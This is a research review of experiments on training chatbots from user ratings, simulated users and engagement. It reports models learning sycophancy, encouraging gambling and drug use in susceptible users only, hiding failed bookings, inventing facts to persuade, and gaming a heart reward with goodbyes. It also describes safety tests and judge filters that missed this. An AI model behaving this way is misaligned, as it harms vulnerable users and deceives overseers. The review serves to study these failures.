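People rated replies that endorsed the user 9 to 15% higher in quality. Endorsement also affected ratings more than the supposed author did. When Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the same text, their quality ratings rose by 0.64, compared with 0.90 for endorsement.

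In these experiments, ratings and stated intentions to return moved in the same direction, though nobody measured whether participants would actually have come back. This means a company can't remove the advantage that answers gain by agreeing with users simply by replacing ratings with return visits. The experiments did not vary how conversations ended, so they don't contradict the prediction that the two signals will diverge at the end of a conversation.

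Small differences in ratings can matter in training. The experiments don't show how points on a seven-point scale translate into thumbs-ups. But even if agreeing with the user raised the thumbs-up rate by only a tenth, ten rounds of training a chatbot to imitate the answers users liked would increase the share of answers that agree with the user from 30% to 53%.

Participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the experiment that varied the stated author, participants who saw the adviser as more objective were also more strongly affected by its endorsement. Users may therefore rate flattery highly because they mistake it for good judgment.

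The letters participants wrote to the other person provide some evidence of a change in behaviour. Participants apologised or admitted fault in 75% of letters after a disapproving reply and 50% after an endorsing one. But the disapproving reply told them they were wrong, and the experiments had no neutral version for comparison. Cheng and colleagues tried one and found that people often took it as approval. So the results can't show how much of the difference comes from flattery and how much from criticism, which may itself lower ratings and encourage apologies.

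### Sycophancy compared with a neutral chatbot

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) used three versions of a chatbot in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. The sycophantic version agreed with users and supported their views. The challenging version questioned their views and offered counterarguments. The neutral version used a second model call to remove validating language from ordinary answers. All three ran on GPT-4o with the same instructions about tone and format.

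In one experiment, 500 people described a personal situation and had a short conversation about it with each of the three chatbots, in random order and without labels. They then chose the one they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. The subject of the conversation and the order of the chatbots made no measurable difference.

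The reasons people gave were mostly about the experience of the conversation. Those who chose the sycophantic chatbot were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. In a separate experiment with 391 people, the sycophantic chatbot was rated 0.73 standard deviations higher than the neutral one for validation and recognition of people's strengths, and 0.54 higher for understanding and care. For practical advice and new perspectives, the difference was only 0.07 and could easily be due to chance.

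Ibrahim and colleagues also asked another 228 participants in advance what they wanted from a chatbot, and the answers differed from what people chose. These participants valued care and validation much more from someone close to them than from an AI system, but valued practical advice equally from both. A company that asked users what they want would therefore learn to offer less comfort than one that watched which chatbot they chose.

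To test whether people tire of constant agreement, the researchers followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. They randomly assigned most of them to one of the three chatbots for 12 conversations about personal matters and left the rest without one. Throughout the study, participants with the sycophantic chatbot felt better understood than those with either of the other two, and found their conversations more helpful. The advantage in feeling understood grew over time, although the chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations.

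Compared with the neutral group, the sycophantic group also became more inclined to seek advice from their chatbot rather than from friends and family, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale (0.19 standard deviations). They were less satisfied with their real social interactions, averaging 5.51 points against 5.70, though they spent about as much time with other people. These effects are small and hard to see in live feedback, because a user who is slightly less satisfied with other people may still rate the chatbot highly.

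The three weeks of sessions can't show whether sycophancy keeps customers, because the researchers paid participants for the sessions and gave them a bonus for completing all of them. About 84% did so, with no significant difference between the chatbots. The prompts were also about questionable actions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where a sycophantic answer differs most from a neutral one. Agreement might not make people prefer an answer to a question about tax rates or train times.

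In a further experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make participants blame the other person in a conflict more, or take that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. This suggests that the effect Cheng and colleagues found on willingness to repair a conflict came partly from the criticism in their comparison replies. However, the studies measured different outcomes, so the two results don't directly conflict. People still preferred the sycophantic chatbot when the comparison was neutral, so that preference is the better-supported finding for anyone who trains on ratings.

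### Warmth, tone and errors

Warmth and agreement usually come together, but Cheng and colleagues varied them separately in one of the experiments with imagined disputes. Half the replies were friendly, informal and emotional, and half were neutral and machine-like, whichever side they took. The style did not significantly affect how people rated the reply's quality or whether they intended to return. People seemed to favor replies that told them they were right, whether or not the tone was warm.

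The one exception was that endorsement increased trust in the chatbot's integrity less when the reply was also warm, perhaps because warm agreement looked more like flattery. But the estimate is very uncertain, with a confidence interval that reaches almost to zero, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes another experiment, by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, in which people trusted a more conversational chatbot more, even when its information was plainly wrong. A conversational manner involves more than warmth, since it also makes an answer seem tailored to the question, and trusting information is different from liking advice. Together, the two experiments suggest that tone matters more when people have no view of their own to protect, although neither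 tested this directly.

Selecting for warmth may increase errors, even if users want only the warmth. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote answers from real conversations in a warmer style while trying to keep the content the same. They then trained five language models to imitate the rewritten answers and compared each retrained model with its original version on questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

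The warm models' error rate was 7.43 percentage points higher on average. The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. Warm answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average gap only to 6.99 points. All but the smallest model did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a company that relied on such tests might miss the problem.

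As a control, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models. So further training alone did not cause the errors, although the warm and cold answers may have differed in more than warmth.

Nobody rated the answers in this experiment, so it provides no evidence that users prefer warm models. It shows what might happen if they do and a company trains a model on that preference. Habits that appear together in the text a model learned from, such as comforting people and not contradicting them, can also change together in later training. If errors rise after a model is trained on users' reactions, the rise would therefore be poor evidence that users approved of the errors.

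### Evidence that people reward accuracy

Users do care about the truth. Annotators favoured truthful answers in the Anthropic data, and they usually chose a well-explained correction over a persuasive falsehood. When people chose between three chatbots, 45.4% did not choose the sycophantic one, even when discussing their own lives. Those who preferred the challenging chatbot were more likely than those who preferred the sycophantic one to say that it gave the most objective advice. A company that trains one model on everyone's ratings gives these people a chatbot suited to the majority.

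Dolan (2026), in *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust*, reports that people of varying ideologies, including strong believers in conspiracy theories, trusted news chatbots that presented balanced viewpoints. This counts against the idea that users approve only of answers that take their side. But news is less personal than a quarrel with a partner, and users given a choice might still pick a chatbot that agrees with them over a balanced one they trust.

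In Liao and Sundar's experiment, giving people a way to verify the chatbot's information made them more sceptical. A company could therefore change which answers users rate highly by changing the product's features, much as a reminder about accuracy changed what people were willing to share. A verification tool would help less with personal advice, where there is often nothing to look up.

It is less clear whether people dislike flattery once they notice it. The public complaints about OpenAI's April 2025 update came from users who had noticed it. But at the end of the three-week trial, participants correctly rated the sycophantic chatbot as more validating than the others, and they had still found it more helpful. They may have recognised that the chatbot was supportive without concluding that its praise was insincere. An experiment could test this by telling half the participants that a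 chatbot agrees with everyone and then comparing the two groups' ratings.

### Arousal, moral language and novelty

No published experiment appears to have varied only the emotional arousal, moral language or novelty of a chatbot's answer and measured how people rate it. Research on sharing has studied these features the longest, but they remain almost untested for chatbots.

The closest evidence on arousal is the comparison between warm and neutral replies. The warm replies included emotion, which barely changed the ratings. But warmth is not necessarily high in arousal, and none of the replies was deliberately angry, so the prediction that warmth will earn more approval than anger has no direct test. Warm replies had no general advantage, which is a reason to expect a smaller gap than the prediction suggests.

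The replies about disputes did contain moral judgments of the user, and people gave higher ratings to replies that cleared the user of wrongdoing. This fits half of the prediction about moral language, that it lowers ratings when aimed at the user. However, Cheng and colleagues varied the verdict, not the strength of the wording. "You were wrong to do that" and "what you did was shameful" might get the same rating, in which case only the verdict would matter. Testing the other half of the prediction would require replies that condemn the user's opponent in milder and stronger terms.

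People rated the sycophantic and neutral chatbots about equally on a measure that combined practical advice with new perspectives, yet they preferred the sycophantic one. This weakly supports the prediction that agreement will earn more approval than new information. But the researchers did not control how much of the information was new to each participant, and comparing two chatbots that offer equally little new information can't show how users would respond to more of it.

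## Training on simulated users

In most experiments on how people judge chatbot answers, the chatbot stays the same however people rate it. When a company trains on live feedback, the ratings change the chatbot, and users then rate the changed version. Testing this on real people would be expensive, and unethical if the chatbot might learn to encourage drug use, so several teams have used language models to play the users. These studies show what repeated training does with a given set of preferences. They are weaker evidence of what real users prefer, because the researchers partly write those preferences into the simulated users' instructions.

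### Repeated training on thumbs

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model with ordinary safety training. In each round, it answered simulated users, whose opening messages another model had written in advance. A language model then scored each answer from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. Real users give ratings only now and then, but the researchers had found that models can't follow an instruction to do the same, so they counted the top-scoring sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model on both kinds of example and used the updated version in the next round.

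| Setting | What earned high scores | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling, theft or drug use | To encourage the habit and leave out its consequences |
| Booking | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, carry on as if nothing had happened, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice | A good experience after trying something risky, such as smoking | To leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
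| Politics | Agreement with the user's ideology | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model was rather sycophantic about politics and sometimes gave poor advice, but otherwise behaved well. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her to keep a close eye on the inventory.

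The speed surprised the researchers because, as the covariance formula implies, this kind of training can only reinforce answers the model already gives by chance. The safety-trained model must occasionally have been a little more encouraging than usual, and each round of training built on those answers. Williams and colleagues saw the same pattern in three Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

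How well these results apply to real users depends on the setting. In conversations about overspending, the researchers told the scoring model that the user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". In conversations about politics, they told it that the user preferred answers that matched the user's ideology. These two settings therefore show how far training shifts a model's behavior when users have such a preference, but not how common that preference is. In the advice setting, risky actions consistently led to better ratings, which the researchers themselves call unrealistic.

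The booking result is more informative because nobody instructed the simulated users to reward lies. Their instructions said only that they disliked errors, which is true of most people, and they couldn't see that the tool had failed. This fits the prediction that ratings reward accuracy only where users can check it. However, the chatbot's instructions pointed out that users wouldn't know about an error unless the chatbot mentioned it. A real traveller would also eventually discover the missing ticket, but training counted only scores given during a two-turn conversation.

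### Singling out susceptible users

Most people with a gambling problem probably don't want a chatbot to encourage it. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Susceptible users rated encouragement highly, and the others gave high scores when the chatbot tried to talk them out of the habit. Notes at the start of each conversation described the user's character, such as someone who trusted the chatbot completely or someone who made their own decisions.

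Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In one example, a model trained on a population that was 10% susceptible received two versions of a conversation with a man who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was struggling to stay awake at work. The model told him to take a small hit when the notes described him as dependent on the chatbot's guidance, but suggested exercise or meditation when they described him as open to other ways of managing stress.

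An invented example shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose that susceptible users score encouragement 9 and a warning 3, while everyone else scores encouragement 2 and a warning 8. The average scores are then

- encourage everyone: 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 2 = 2.14
- warn everyone: 0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × 8 = 7.90
- encourage only susceptible users: 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 8 = 8.02.

Encouraging only the susceptible 2% of users raises the average rating by just 0.12 points over warning everyone, so a company that watched only the average would hardly notice the change. Feedback from the other 98% doesn't prevent this behavior, because selection works on each prompt separately and the prompt includes the notes about the user.

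In one version, the notes described susceptible users as liking red and the others as liking blue, with no mention of gullibility, and the model learned the harmful behaviour faster than before. Williams and colleagues suggest that describing someone as gullible may make a safety-trained model more careful at first. In another version, half the users were susceptible, and the model could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% with the others, so its poor targeting also harmed users who had not rewarded the behaviour.

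Real users give feedback far less often than the simulated users, who scored every answer. On Meta AI, only about one message in a thousand receives a heart. If susceptible users made up 2% of the population and rated as often as everyone else, a million answers across all users would get about 20 hearts from them. A company with a very large user base could still collect thousands of these hearts, but they would be noisier than scores from simulated users who always want the same thing.

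A small minority of users can also damage a model's behaviour more generally. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, simulated conversations with ordinary and biased users and trained a model on the results. When 10% of the users were biased, the model became clearly less honest on a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Standard tests can detect a general decline like this more easily than harm that affects only a few users.

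### What tests and safeguards missed

Williams and colleagues gave their trained models two of the sycophancy tests developed by Sharma and colleagues, and a test of toxic language. Models trained entirely on susceptible users often scored about the same as the original model. When 2% of the users were susceptible, the scores did not differ.

The harmful behaviour spread beyond the training conversations, though. A model trained in the advice setting also learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. The sycophancy tests probably missed the problem because they use quiz questions and requests for feedback on texts such as poems, which don't resemble a conversation with someone who wants permission to gamble. A company would have to examine conversations like those it trained on to find such behaviour.

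Adding safety data did little to help. The researchers mixed public collections of good and bad answers into every round of training, and in some runs these made up 75% of the data. The therapy model remained almost as harmful, but it did better on the standard tests. A company that relied on those tests might conclude it had solved the problem.

Filtering worked somewhat better. Before training, a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, removed the conversations it rated harmful. Williams and colleagues tried judging with a short instruction, a long list of principles, and a five-point scale with a strict cut-off. They also tried using the removed conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was best in every setting.

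In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead. One user who wanted to fly to Bali had mentioned worrying about monkeys at the temples. The model's written reasoning contained a plan to suggest other dates or destinations with fewer monkeys, but no plan to tell the user that the flight search had failed. The judge missed much of this steering, although its instructions described hiding errors from the user as deceptive.

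In therapy and politics, the judge recognised most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. A stronger judge would probably catch more of the subtle steering, but it would still need a cutoff, and training would still favour whatever scored best among the conversations that passed.

Reading the model's reasoning would not have been a reliable safeguard either. When the researchers asked the therapy model to reason before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. However, their instructions pushed the model unusually hard to find deeper motives, so the reasoning may not reflect how it arrived at its answers.

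### Training for sales, votes and likes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to please an audience instead of a single user. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign speeches for congressional candidates and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article.

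For each of 1,024 products, candidates or articles, the model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 audience members, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, and each chose the version they preferred. The model then learned to imitate the version that most of the audience chose. This is best-of-N sampling with N = 2 and an audience in place of the reward model. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience members thought of both versions.

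The gains in popularity were small. After training with text feedback, Qwen's posts beat the original model's in 57.5% of comparisons, and Llama's sales pitches beat the original model's in 55.9%. Qwen's pitches won only 50.5%, hardly better than chance. The table shows how often another model, GPT-4o, found a problem in new texts before and after this training.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
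|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Populist rhetoric in speeches | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation in speeches | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Unsafe encouragement in posts | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

The most striking figure in the paper is a 188.6% increase in disinformation in Qwen's posts, from about 17 to 49 posts out of 1,024. An increase this large is unlikely to be chance. But Llama's disinformation rate fell by 29% while its posts also became more popular, so gaining popularity did not require more disinformation. Some of the other relative increases are based on very few texts. The 14% rise in misrepresentation in Llama's pitches, for example, is about three more pitches, which could easily be chance.

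"Disinformation" also has a narrow meaning here. GPT-4o checked whether a text contained numbers or statistics missing from the source. For example, one post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, while the article reported at least 78. This test misses invented claims without numbers, and it counts true figures as disinformation if the model remembered them from elsewhere.

The rise in populist rhetoric is the most consistent result. El and Zou repeated the experiments with a second audience, whose members were described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populist rhetoric increased in both models, with both training methods and for both audiences. Misrepresentation in sales pitches also rose with the second audience, but disinformation in speeches did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

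In one speech, the original model called the candidate a "defender of our Constitution". The trained versions opposed "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". This wording blames an opponent in moral and emotional terms, much like tweets that spread well among people who share the author's politics. GPT-4o looked for stock phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken", so the result concerns the style of the speech rather than its accuracy.

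The sizes of these changes are less certain than their direction. The untrained models received no information about the audience, so their rates should have been about the same in both sets of experiments. Yet untrained Llama used populist rhetoric in 23.0% of speeches in one set and 20.9% in the other. Its disinformation rate in posts was 7.8% in one set and 5.9% in the other. Different test items or chance might explain these gaps, which are about as large as most of the changes after training.

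El and Zou also checked whether real people shared the simulated shoppers' taste. They showed 38 participants pairs of pitches for 49 products, one written by Llama before training and one after. Participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, almost exactly the same rate as the simulated shoppers. The statistical test treated all 925 choices as independent, although the same people judged many pairs, so it overstates how certain the result is.

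This check shows that a model can become more persuasive to people by training on simulated users, but it provides little evidence about whether people reward deception. At a rate of 2.6%, only one or two of the 49 trained pitches would have contained a misrepresentation, so people must have preferred them mostly for other reasons.

The simulated shoppers saw the two pitches but not the original product description, so they could not penalize the model for inventing a feature. A real customer can return a phone case made of the wrong material. The simulated voters also compared two speeches written for the public, while someone using an assistant judges answers to their own question. The experiments are therefore closer to the research on sharing than to private ratings.

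### Newer simulations and real ratings

No published study appears to have repeated the training in either experiment with live feedback from real users or with a leading commercial model. In the closest recent simulation, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. A newer and larger Qwen model played the juror and output the probability that it would convict after each of three rounds. The reward was mainly the increase in that probability.

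Each prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could identify invented claims more reliably than in an open-ended conversation. The juror started with a 10% probability of convicting. The larger of the two main models raised this by an average of 37 percentage points before training and 86 points after. The number of invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Logical arguments were also associated with larger increases in the probability of convicting, so honest persuasion was effective too, but the reward did not distinguish it from invented claims.

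Some of the invented claims may have been mistakes, because the models became worse at recognising that such claims were false as training went on. But when Wei and colleagues trained them to recognise these claims, they became almost perfect at it and still used about as many dishonest or coercive tactics as before. Penalising each of these tactics cut their number by more than half, but the models then gained much less in persuasiveness. The study measured changes in belief rather than approval, and the same model played the juror and identified the tactics. Still, it shows that the tendency to invent facts under this kind of reward is not limited to the older models or to one measure of disinformation.

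Better language models don't necessarily simulate users more realistically. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 tasks. The simulators gave uniformly more positive feedback than the people did, and more capable models did not always match people more closely. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four models predicted whether users had been satisfied with parts of a personalised research report. They did no better than always guessing the more common answer. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites further evidence that role-playing models are more predictable and cooperative than people.

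These differences could distort a training experiment in either direction. A simulated user who is too easily pleased may not penalise bad answers, which would weaken the pressure on the model to improve. But one who always wants the same thing gives a much clearer signal than a real person, which would make any bias easier to learn. Rates of harm in simulations are therefore a poor guide to rates in a deployed chatbot.

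In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ratings from real users. The ratings came from an earlier study in which 1,500 people from 75 countries wrote their own prompts and rated the answers of various models. Two years later, 530 of the same people talked to the original and trained models without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained models, which were also wordier, more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a personal relationship with the user.

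Nobody built a preference for sycophancy into these ratings, so the study is better evidence than either simulation that people's own reactions can make a model more sycophantic. The traits are much milder than encouraging theft or drug use, and the study did not repeat the cycle of rating and training. Its participants were paid and rated several answers side by side. Training a version for each person worked only slightly better than pooling everyone's ratings. On ordinary subjects, people's tastes may differ too little, or each person may give too few ratings, for a model to learn very different behaviour for each user.

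Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each participant in the same experiment. The simulated participants ranked the models in the same overall order as the real ones, but reproduced individual judgments poorly. They also chose different topics and were much more alike than real people. Simulated users may therefore be good enough to predict which of two models most people will prefer, as the sales experiment also suggests. They are less suitable for studying how a chatbot would treat an unusual 2% of its users, because that depends on individual differences that simulated users reproduce badly.

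## Meta's live tests of training on reactions and engagement

Two teams at Meta have published results from training chatbots on the reactions of real users instead of simulated ones. Han and colleagues rewarded Meta AI for answers that were likely to get a heart reaction. Nie and colleagues spent 15 months making the company's character chatbots more engaging, and relied less on live signals than Han and colleagues did.

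### Rewarding Meta AI for hearts

The heart experiment compared three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. In all three, the engineers gave a weight of 0.7 to helpfulness, as predicted from annotators' choices, and 0.3 to safety. The weight on predicted hearts was 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in the version Han and colleagues called moderate and 0.3 in the one they called aggressive. Each reward scored answers to a different set of prompts, such as messages from real users for hearts and hostile requests for safety.

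The team then randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers to hostile requests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

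Users give hearts to about 0.1% of messages, so a gain of 28% means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 37% for the aggressive version and from 1% to 19% for the moderate one. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every message as independent, although one user can send many messages and may give hearts freely. With a wider interval, the aggressive version's gain would still be distinguishable from zero, but the moderate version's may not be.

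Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because only differences between the reward model's scores are meaningful. Adding 10 points to every score would leave the reward model's predictions unchanged but shrink the 16% loss to about 2%. Converting the score differences into predicted annotator choices gives a better sense of their size. The aggressive version scored 0.25 points below the baseline, so an annotator would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. For the moderate version, the figure is about 52%. These losses are modest on average, but the averages could hide a few very bad answers.

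The most visible change was in tone. Answers became more cheerful and contained more exclamation marks, and a separate sentiment classifier also rated them as more positive. Their length hardly changed (+1% in the moderate version and −2% in the aggressive one). The team had checked in advance that the heart model's scores depended little on length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where users already gave the most hearts. The gain is therefore weak evidence about whether Meta AI became better at answering factual questions.

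### How "bye" spread

Both heart-trained versions tended to close the conversation. They ended answers with a question, such as how else they could help, about half as often as the baseline did. In one example, a user had just greeted the chatbot, and the heart model gave the higher score to a reply that said it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. When a user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye turn after turn.

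The chatbot said "bye" more often after training because users often give a heart as they leave. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. If each round of training had only reweighted the chatbot's messages in proportion to their hearts, the share containing "bye" would have doubled from 0.72% to 1.4% after one round and reached 2.9% after two. The observed shares were 2.0% and 2.8%.

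The calculation is only an illustration, despite the similar numbers, because the real method used best-of-N sampling, a drift penalty and two other rewards. The moderate and aggressive versions also came from separate training runs, not from successive rounds. But the calculation shows that a twofold difference in ratings can make a habit several times as common within a few rounds.

The added goodbyes explain little of the 28% gain in hearts. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, which would have raised the number of hearts by only about 2% even if every added goodbye had earned hearts at twice the average rate. Most of the gain must have come from the brighter tone, farewells without the word "bye", or other changes.

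The added goodbyes probably earned even less than that. In the original data, a satisfied user who was leaving could both prompt a goodbye from the chatbot and react to it with a heart. That doesn't apply to a goodbye in the middle of a conversation or in reply to gibberish, so a reward model that predicted users' reactions perfectly would have given these messages low scores. The actual model had learned to associate "bye" with hearts, and the chatbot exploited this, which is reward hacking. Han and colleagues limited the problem by keeping the weight on hearts low, and they suggest that future training should require a minimum level of helpfulness instead of adding the scores together.

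### Fifteen versions of a character chatbot

Users of Meta's platforms can create, share and chat with characters that have their own personalities. Nie and colleagues trained seven versions of the model behind these characters before its public launch in July 2024 and eight more after it.

The main reward throughout was a prediction of which answer annotators would find more engaging. The team preferred annotators' judgements because it could control their quality, while live signals remained noisy even after heavy filtering. It used predictions of thumbs-ups and further messages only to help select answers for the chatbot to imitate, not as rewards in reinforcement learning, so the results don't show what happens when a company trains directly on engagement.

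Users' live behaviour had more influence on which versions and methods the team chose. The team ran week-long A/B tests of every new version and of promising changes to the training recipe. In one test, a different reinforcement learning method raised engagement breadth (the average share of periods in which users engaged) by 1.5%, and the team adopted it. In another, training on conversations with the latest version instead of older ones raised breadth by 1.6% and depth (the average amount of engagement among active users) by 10.6%.

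The table shows results for the versions after launch. A win rate is the share of prompts for which the reward model preferred the new version's answer to the previous version's.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, users' prompts | Win rate, internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4%* | +3.5%* | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4%* | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
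| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05%* | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4%* | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

\* The 95% confidence interval includes zero.

Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight versions as improvements on both measures, but version 8's estimated change in breadth is slightly negative. If all these changes had lasted and compounded, breadth would have grown by about a fifth and depth by roughly three quarters. That assumption is generous because a one-week test can't show whether users later tired of a new version.

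Some of the gains came mostly from pictures rather than the wording of answers. Version 9 let users ask a character for pictures, and in a comparison with a text-only version, this feature had an effect of 1.7%, about the same as version 9's whole gain in breadth. In version 10, characters began to send pictures without being asked, which the team describes as the main reason for that version's gain. The large increases in depth from versions 11 and 13 are more likely to have come from changes in the conversation itself, but the tests don't show which changes mattered.

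### Version 12 and the cap on win rates

Version 12 should have been the best so far, judging by the reward model's scores on users' prompts, but breadth stayed the same and depth fell. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had optimised too hard against the reward model and pushed the chatbot towards answers that the reward model could not judge reliably. The low win rate on prompts from internal testers supports this, because a real improvement should have shown up there too.

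The team's tests show that its reward models go out of date quickly. Annotators chatted with characters and chose between two answers at each turn. A reward model trained only on earlier data predicted their choices correctly about 50% to 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After the engineers added data from the new conversations, accuracy on those conversations rose to between 63% and 67%. A chatbot that changes a lot in one step can therefore write answers that the reward model has hardly learned to compare.

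After version 12, the team decided to keep win rates below 65%, ideally around 60%, and to treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning.

The evidence for the exact cap is thin because it comes mainly from one failure, version 12. Version 14 had a win rate of 68.1% on users' prompts, above the 65% cap, and still produced the largest gain in breadth. (A second reward model, which compared the two answers directly, put its win rate at 64.0%.) Version 11 was also above the cap. The gap between the two win rates distinguishes version 12 from the successful versions better than the cap does. It was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version. A company that copied only the cap might miss this warning sign.

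Version 12's main reward came from annotators, so its failure also shows that over-optimisation is not limited to live feedback. But Nie and colleagues cite that failure as one of their reasons for keeping live signals out of reinforcement learning.

### Four biases in live signals

The other reasons were four biases the team found in models trained to predict users' reactions. The first arises because users tend to wait for a concrete answer before giving a thumbs-up, so a model trained on these ratings learns to prefer long answers to useful clarifying questions.

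Goodbyes cause a similar problem. Users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when messages tend to contain thanks and good wishes, so the model learns to reward flattery. Nie and colleagues compare this to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT. Two Meta teams found the same association in different products, using heart reactions in one and thumbs-up ratings in the other.

The ratio of positive to negative ratings also differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and requests for images. Suppose 90% of ratings are positive in one use and 60% in the other. A model could then predict ratings fairly well by recognising the use, without learning anything about what makes an answer good.

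Finally, a user's mood carries over from earlier turns. Someone who enjoyed the last three messages may give the fourth a thumbs-up even if it is mediocre. The team found that its models relied too much on earlier signs of satisfaction and too little on the answer they were supposed to score.

Differences in users' moods and in what they use the model for matter less when engineers compare several answers to the same prompt, because the use and the earlier conversation are then the same for every answer. They matter more if engineers discard every prompt whose best answer falls below a minimum score, since this would remove many prompts from uses with low ratings. They can also make a reward model appear more accurate than it is. Given a random message that got a heart and a random one that did not, the model built by Han and colleagues scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the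 time. But the two messages usually come from different conversations, so some of that accuracy may come from detecting happy users.

Han and colleagues checked whether a reward model can learn to compare answers from training examples that each contain a single answer. They took a public set of answer pairs, kept one answer from each pair at random, and labelled it as preferred or rejected. This model was only about 3% less accurate at choosing between two answers than one trained on full pairs. But because they chose at random, every prompt was equally likely to get a good or a bad label. The test therefore excluded the problem that Nie and colleagues describe, in which some conversations attract far more approval than others.

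There is better evidence that the heart model could judge answers. Before the main experiment, Han and colleagues used it to score the answers of ten earlier chatbots to the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts in live A/B tests. Because every chatbot answered the same prompts, the users' moods and purposes can't explain this result. However, none of these chatbots had been trained to earn hearts, and the repeated goodbyes appeared only when the engineers began to train on the score.

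### Advertisements trained on clicks

A third team at Meta avoided some of these biases by comparing texts for the same advertisement. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a model that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. Its reward model learned from about 7 million pairs of ads that had the same picture, title and target audience but different texts. In each pair, the text with more clicks per display counted as better.

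The reward model picked the better text in only about 57% of new pairs, but that was enough to be useful. In a ten-week test with 34,849 American advertisers, those who had AdLlama got 6.7% more clicks per display than those whose model had only learned to imitate good ads (about 3.3% versus 3.1%). The confidence interval for the increase runs from roughly 1% to 13%.

Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their texts. Meta's delivery system favours the versions that perform best, so part of the gain in clicks may have come from giving it more texts to choose from. That would be a form of best-of-N sampling, with the system using readers' clicks to select among the texts.

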